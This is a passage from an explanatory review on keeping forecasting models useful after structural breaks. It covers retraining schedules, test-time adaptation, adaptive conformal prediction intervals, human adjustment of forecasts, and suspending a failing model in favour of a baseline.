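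This protection requires a series long enough for the weights to settle, and corrections that change slowly compared with the wait for outcomes. The scheme also has to learn from the same outcomes used to judge its predictions. When it learned from provisional figures for electricity demand, it improved predictions for only four of the seven zones, as measured by the final figures. Learning from the final figures restored the improvement in all seven, even with a delay of 30 days.

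More elaborate weights do not necessarily improve a combined forecast. Kim and colleagues explain that estimating weights introduces errors, which is why an equal average often beats weights that are meant to be optimal. They also cite a reanalysis of a well-known forecasting contest, in which a combination beat two of its three components only a little more than half the time.

### Retraining on a schedule or after an alarm

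The standard repair is to refit the model with newer data. Organisations can do this at fixed intervals or when a monitor raises an alarm.

*On the retraining frequency of global models in retail demand forecasting* (2025) describes schedules ranging from refitting after every new observation to never refitting. *Analyzing the retraining frequency of global forecasting models* (2025) found that models fitted to many series at once didn't need continuous retraining to stay accurate, and that periodic retraining could cut computing costs by up to 75%. For some purposes, not retraining at all was best. These results describe whole test periods, though, and a schedule that works well on average can still do badly after a break. If a company refits its model once a year and a break comes at a random date, it will use an outdated model for six months on average.

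An alarm shortens that wait, but detection takes time and retraining still needs data from after the break. In the series whose slope changed, an alarm could come in the fifth period after the break. The old line's forecast for the sixth period would be 18 too high. Refitting the line to all 55 readings would reduce the error only to about 15, because 50 of them came before the break. A line fitted to only the last five readings would be right on average, with a typical error of about 7, compared with 5 for someone who knew the new rule. Its typical error would rise to about 20 for a forecast ten periods ahead, because five noisy readings give only a very rough estimate of the slope.

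After an alarm, a modeller should probably retrain on a short window of recent data and forecast only a little way ahead until more data arrive. There is further reason for care if people have been acting on the model's predictions, because the predictions then influence the data.

### Adapting a neural network during use

Retraining a large neural network takes a lot of computation, and updating it on only a few new readings can easily make its predictions worse. Researchers therefore usually leave the network unchanged and train a small add-on that adjusts its inputs or outputs as results come in. This is called test-time adaptation.

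In *Training on the Future*, Fentazi, Ameur and Ksentini (2026) tested four such methods on five standard datasets, letting each method use outcomes only once they would have been available in practice. All four methods improved on the frozen network on one dataset, which contained readings from an electricity transformer. On each of the other four datasets, at least one method made the forecasts significantly worse, and the largest statistically significant improvement was 0.5%. On another series of transformer readings, which drifted a lot, every method that had a detectable effect made the forecasts worse when outcomes took longer to arrive.

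Some earlier tests gave more favourable results because they broke this rule about waiting. The outcomes of a 24-hour forecast aren't all known until 24 hours later, yet these tests let the add-on learn from them after the first hour. Fentazi and colleagues found that such leaks inflated the apparent gains of simple add-ons by up to 110%. On the drifting series, three of these add-ons beat a forecast that repeated the last value when they had the leaked outcomes, and lost to it without them.

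Delayed results also hurt a rule that always used whichever forecast had recently done best, because it kept using a failing forecast until the bad results arrived. On the drifting series, the rule's squared error was 2.75, compared with 1.29 for one frozen model and 1.17 for the median of the forecasts it chose from. The median can be computed without feedback, and one extreme forecast can't move it far.

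The original training mattered more than any adaptation. When Fentazi and colleagues changed how they trained the networks, the error changed by a factor of up to 25. On electricity-use data, networks trained on only the first quarter of the data had squared errors of 86 and 120 without adaptation, while copying the value from the same hour a day earlier gave 6.5. Adaptation reduced the networks' errors to about 6, which is a large improvement but close to the error from copying.

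Other work from 2026 also fits this mixed record. Kim and colleagues report that, with the same type of network, one of the four methods, TAFAS, improved exchange rate forecasts by 17% but worsened forecasts for an electrical transformer by 7.3%. *The Premise Is the Problem* (2026) notes that errors can build up under continual adaptation until the forecasts collapse, so researchers have added mechanisms that reset the model. *Severe but Harmless* (2026) concludes from earlier studies that adaptation has to be tested case by case to see whether it helps.

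A network may not need to be trained on new readings if it can take them as input. In *Towards Principled Test-Time Adaptation for Time Series Forecasting*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared training an add-on on the newest readings with including those readings in the input to the next forecast. Training was not consistently better. *FreshCast* (2026) also leaves the network frozen. It looks up recent stretches of data whose continuations are already known and blends those continuations into the forecast. This lowered the average error of every forecaster on every dataset tested. The continuations were most useful when the network had a short input. Used alone, they reduced the error by 13.4% with an input of 96 readings and by 3.6% with 720.

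These results are weaker than those from the electricity contest, where updating halved the error of a linear regression. The contest's models had missed a huge, lasting change in demand, and daily feedback provided fresh data to correct them. A model that is still nearly right has much less to gain from updating, and noise can easily outweigh the improvement.

### Widening the prediction intervals

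None of these repairs shows how far to trust the repaired forecasts. After a break, prediction intervals computed from errors made before it are usually too narrow. In *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, Gibbs and Candès (2021) propose a method that widens the next interval whenever an outcome falls outside the current one. It can be added to almost any forecasting model.

Ordinary conformal prediction sets the width of an interval from a model's past errors. For a 90% interval, it uses the width that would have contained 90% of them. This works if new errors resemble the old ones, which a break prevents. The adaptive version therefore adjusts the miss rate it allows after every outcome:

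next allowed rate = current allowed rate + γ × (target rate − miss)

Here "miss" is 1 if the outcome fell outside the interval and 0 if it fell inside, and γ is the step size. With a target of 10% and a step of 0.05, each miss lowers the allowed rate by 0.045 and each success raises it by 0.005.

| Outcomes so far | Allowed miss rate | Width of the next interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.100 | Contains 90% of past errors |
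| One miss | 0.055 | Contains 94.5% of past errors |
| Two misses | 0.010 | Contains 99% of past errors |
| Three misses | −0.035 | Infinite |

After the third miss, the interval stays infinite for seven periods, until successes bring the allowed miss rate back up to zero. An infinite interval always contains the outcome, but it doesn't help a shop decide how much stock to order. A smaller step avoids such jumps but adapts more slowly. Gibbs and Candès used a step of 0.005 in their experiments, so the interval would become infinite only after 23 misses in a row.

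The method's guarantee holds for any sequence of data, including one with breaks. With a target of 10% and a step of 0.05, the share of misses over T periods differs from 10% by at most 19/T. Over 1,000 periods, the share must lie between 8.1% and 11.9%, but over 100 periods it could be as high as 29%. With a smaller step of 0.005, the limit is 181/T, so the same precision takes almost ten times as many periods.

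That guarantee covers only the long-run average, not the periods just after a break. A forecaster could have 90 successes followed by ten straight misses and still meet the 10% target exactly. The successes would contribute to the misses, because the method narrows the interval after each success. The guarantee also doesn't ensure that the intervals are useful, since a method could satisfy it by giving infinite intervals in nine periods out of ten and empty intervals in the tenth.

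In practice, the method has done better than this worst case. Gibbs and Candès tested it on the volatility of share prices, including Fannie Mae's during the 2008 financial crisis. Intervals with a fixed allowed miss rate missed far too often, while the adaptive ones stayed close to 90% coverage. But they averaged coverage over about two years of trading, which could hide two weeks of poor coverage. Their method also requires each outcome to be known before the next forecast, and they leave delayed outcomes as an open problem.

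Kim and colleagues added adaptive intervals to their combined forecasts. These beat fixed-width intervals in 13 of 14 tests, on a score that penalises both wide intervals and outcomes that fall outside them. However, widening an interval does not change the central forecast, so the old model in the earlier example would still predict a return to 2, with a more realistic margin of error.

### Human adjustment

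People can know the cause of a break before a model has any data on it. A shop manager who reads that a competitor will open next month can lower the sales forecast at once, whereas an intercept correction can only be made after the first bad month.

It is less clear whether people adjust computer forecasts well. Petropoulos and colleagues review research on these adjustments, most of it from laboratory experiments. Showing people the latest outcome is unlikely to help, because it is noisy and they already pay too much attention to recent events. In one experiment, neither guidance on when to adjust nor a rule against small adjustments made a difference. Adjustments did improve when people could look up what had happened in similar circumstances or could split the judgement into easier parts. Feedback on their average bias over several periods may also help.

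People may also abandon a model after a break when it needs only a simple correction. They lose trust in an algorithm faster than in a human adviser after seeing it make a mistake, and they prefer a forecast they believe came from a person even when the numbers are identical. But human judgement is useful for choosing between models. In one study, people were better than an automatic rule at avoiding the worst models, though worse at finding the best one, and they performed better overall.

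In real breaks, reweighting by hand seemed to help LNQ-ens1 but not the winners of the electricity contest. Laboratory participants may also lack the inside knowledge that the shop manager has, so the experiments could understate what informed people can add. A specific event that the model's data don't yet reflect is the best reason to adjust a forecast, and a much stronger one than a feeling that the forecast looks too low.

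An organisation can find out which of its adjustments help by saving every forecast before and after adjustment, recording the reason for each change, and scoring both versions later. This also produces the feedback on average bias that seems to improve people's judgement. If adjustments are rare, though, it may take years to collect enough.

### When to suspend a model, and what to use instead

Sometimes an organisation should stop letting a model influence decisions altogether. The clearest case is a known change that alters what the model's inputs or outcomes mean, such as a new definition of unemployment or a law that abolishes the tax being forecast. If nobody can correct the input, as a modeller could by subtracting the new interest on current accounts, the organisation should suspend the model on the day the change takes effect rather than wait for bad forecasts.

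In less obvious cases, the organisation can run a baseline alongside the model and compare their errors. For the series whose slope changed, the average squared error of the last five next-period forecasts before the break is about 25 for the fitted line and 54 for a baseline that repeats the last value. Four periods after the break, it is about 79 for the line and 52 for the baseline, so a rule to suspend the model whenever the baseline has the lower average would typically take effect then. Five errors are a small sample, so the rule will sometimes suspend a good model by chance. That mistake roughly doubles the squared error while it lasts, but does much less harm than following the old line for another ten periods.

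The obvious replacement for a failed model is the baseline it was compared against, although a seasonal baseline may also fail if the break has disrupted the seasonal pattern. The replacement needs wide prediction intervals, like those that helped the COVID-19 baseline. If it runs from the start, it will already have a track record when the model fails.

A model that chooses actions needs a different kind of fallback, because a baseline forecast doesn't specify an action. The University of Michigan's hospital could pause its sepsis alerts because nurses and doctors were still examining patients. Zillow could stop buying houses, but it still owned thousands. A power company can't stop supplying electricity, so it needs a second forecasting method and staff who know how to use it. An organisation that has completely automated a decision may have nobody who remembers how to make it by hand.

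When outcomes arrive late or never, there may be no scores to compare, which strengthens the case for limiting the damage before anyone has proved that the model is wrong. For example, a lender whose borrowers take years to repay could respond to a suspected break by making smaller loans and having staff review doubtful cases, at least until the first missed payments show whether the model still works.

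A refitted model can run without affecting decisions until it has outperformed the fallback on data it was not fitted to. Keeping the old model running is also worthwhile, because some breaks reverse. Inflation came down from its 2022 peak, for example, and a model that was badly wrong during a crisis may be the best one available afterward.
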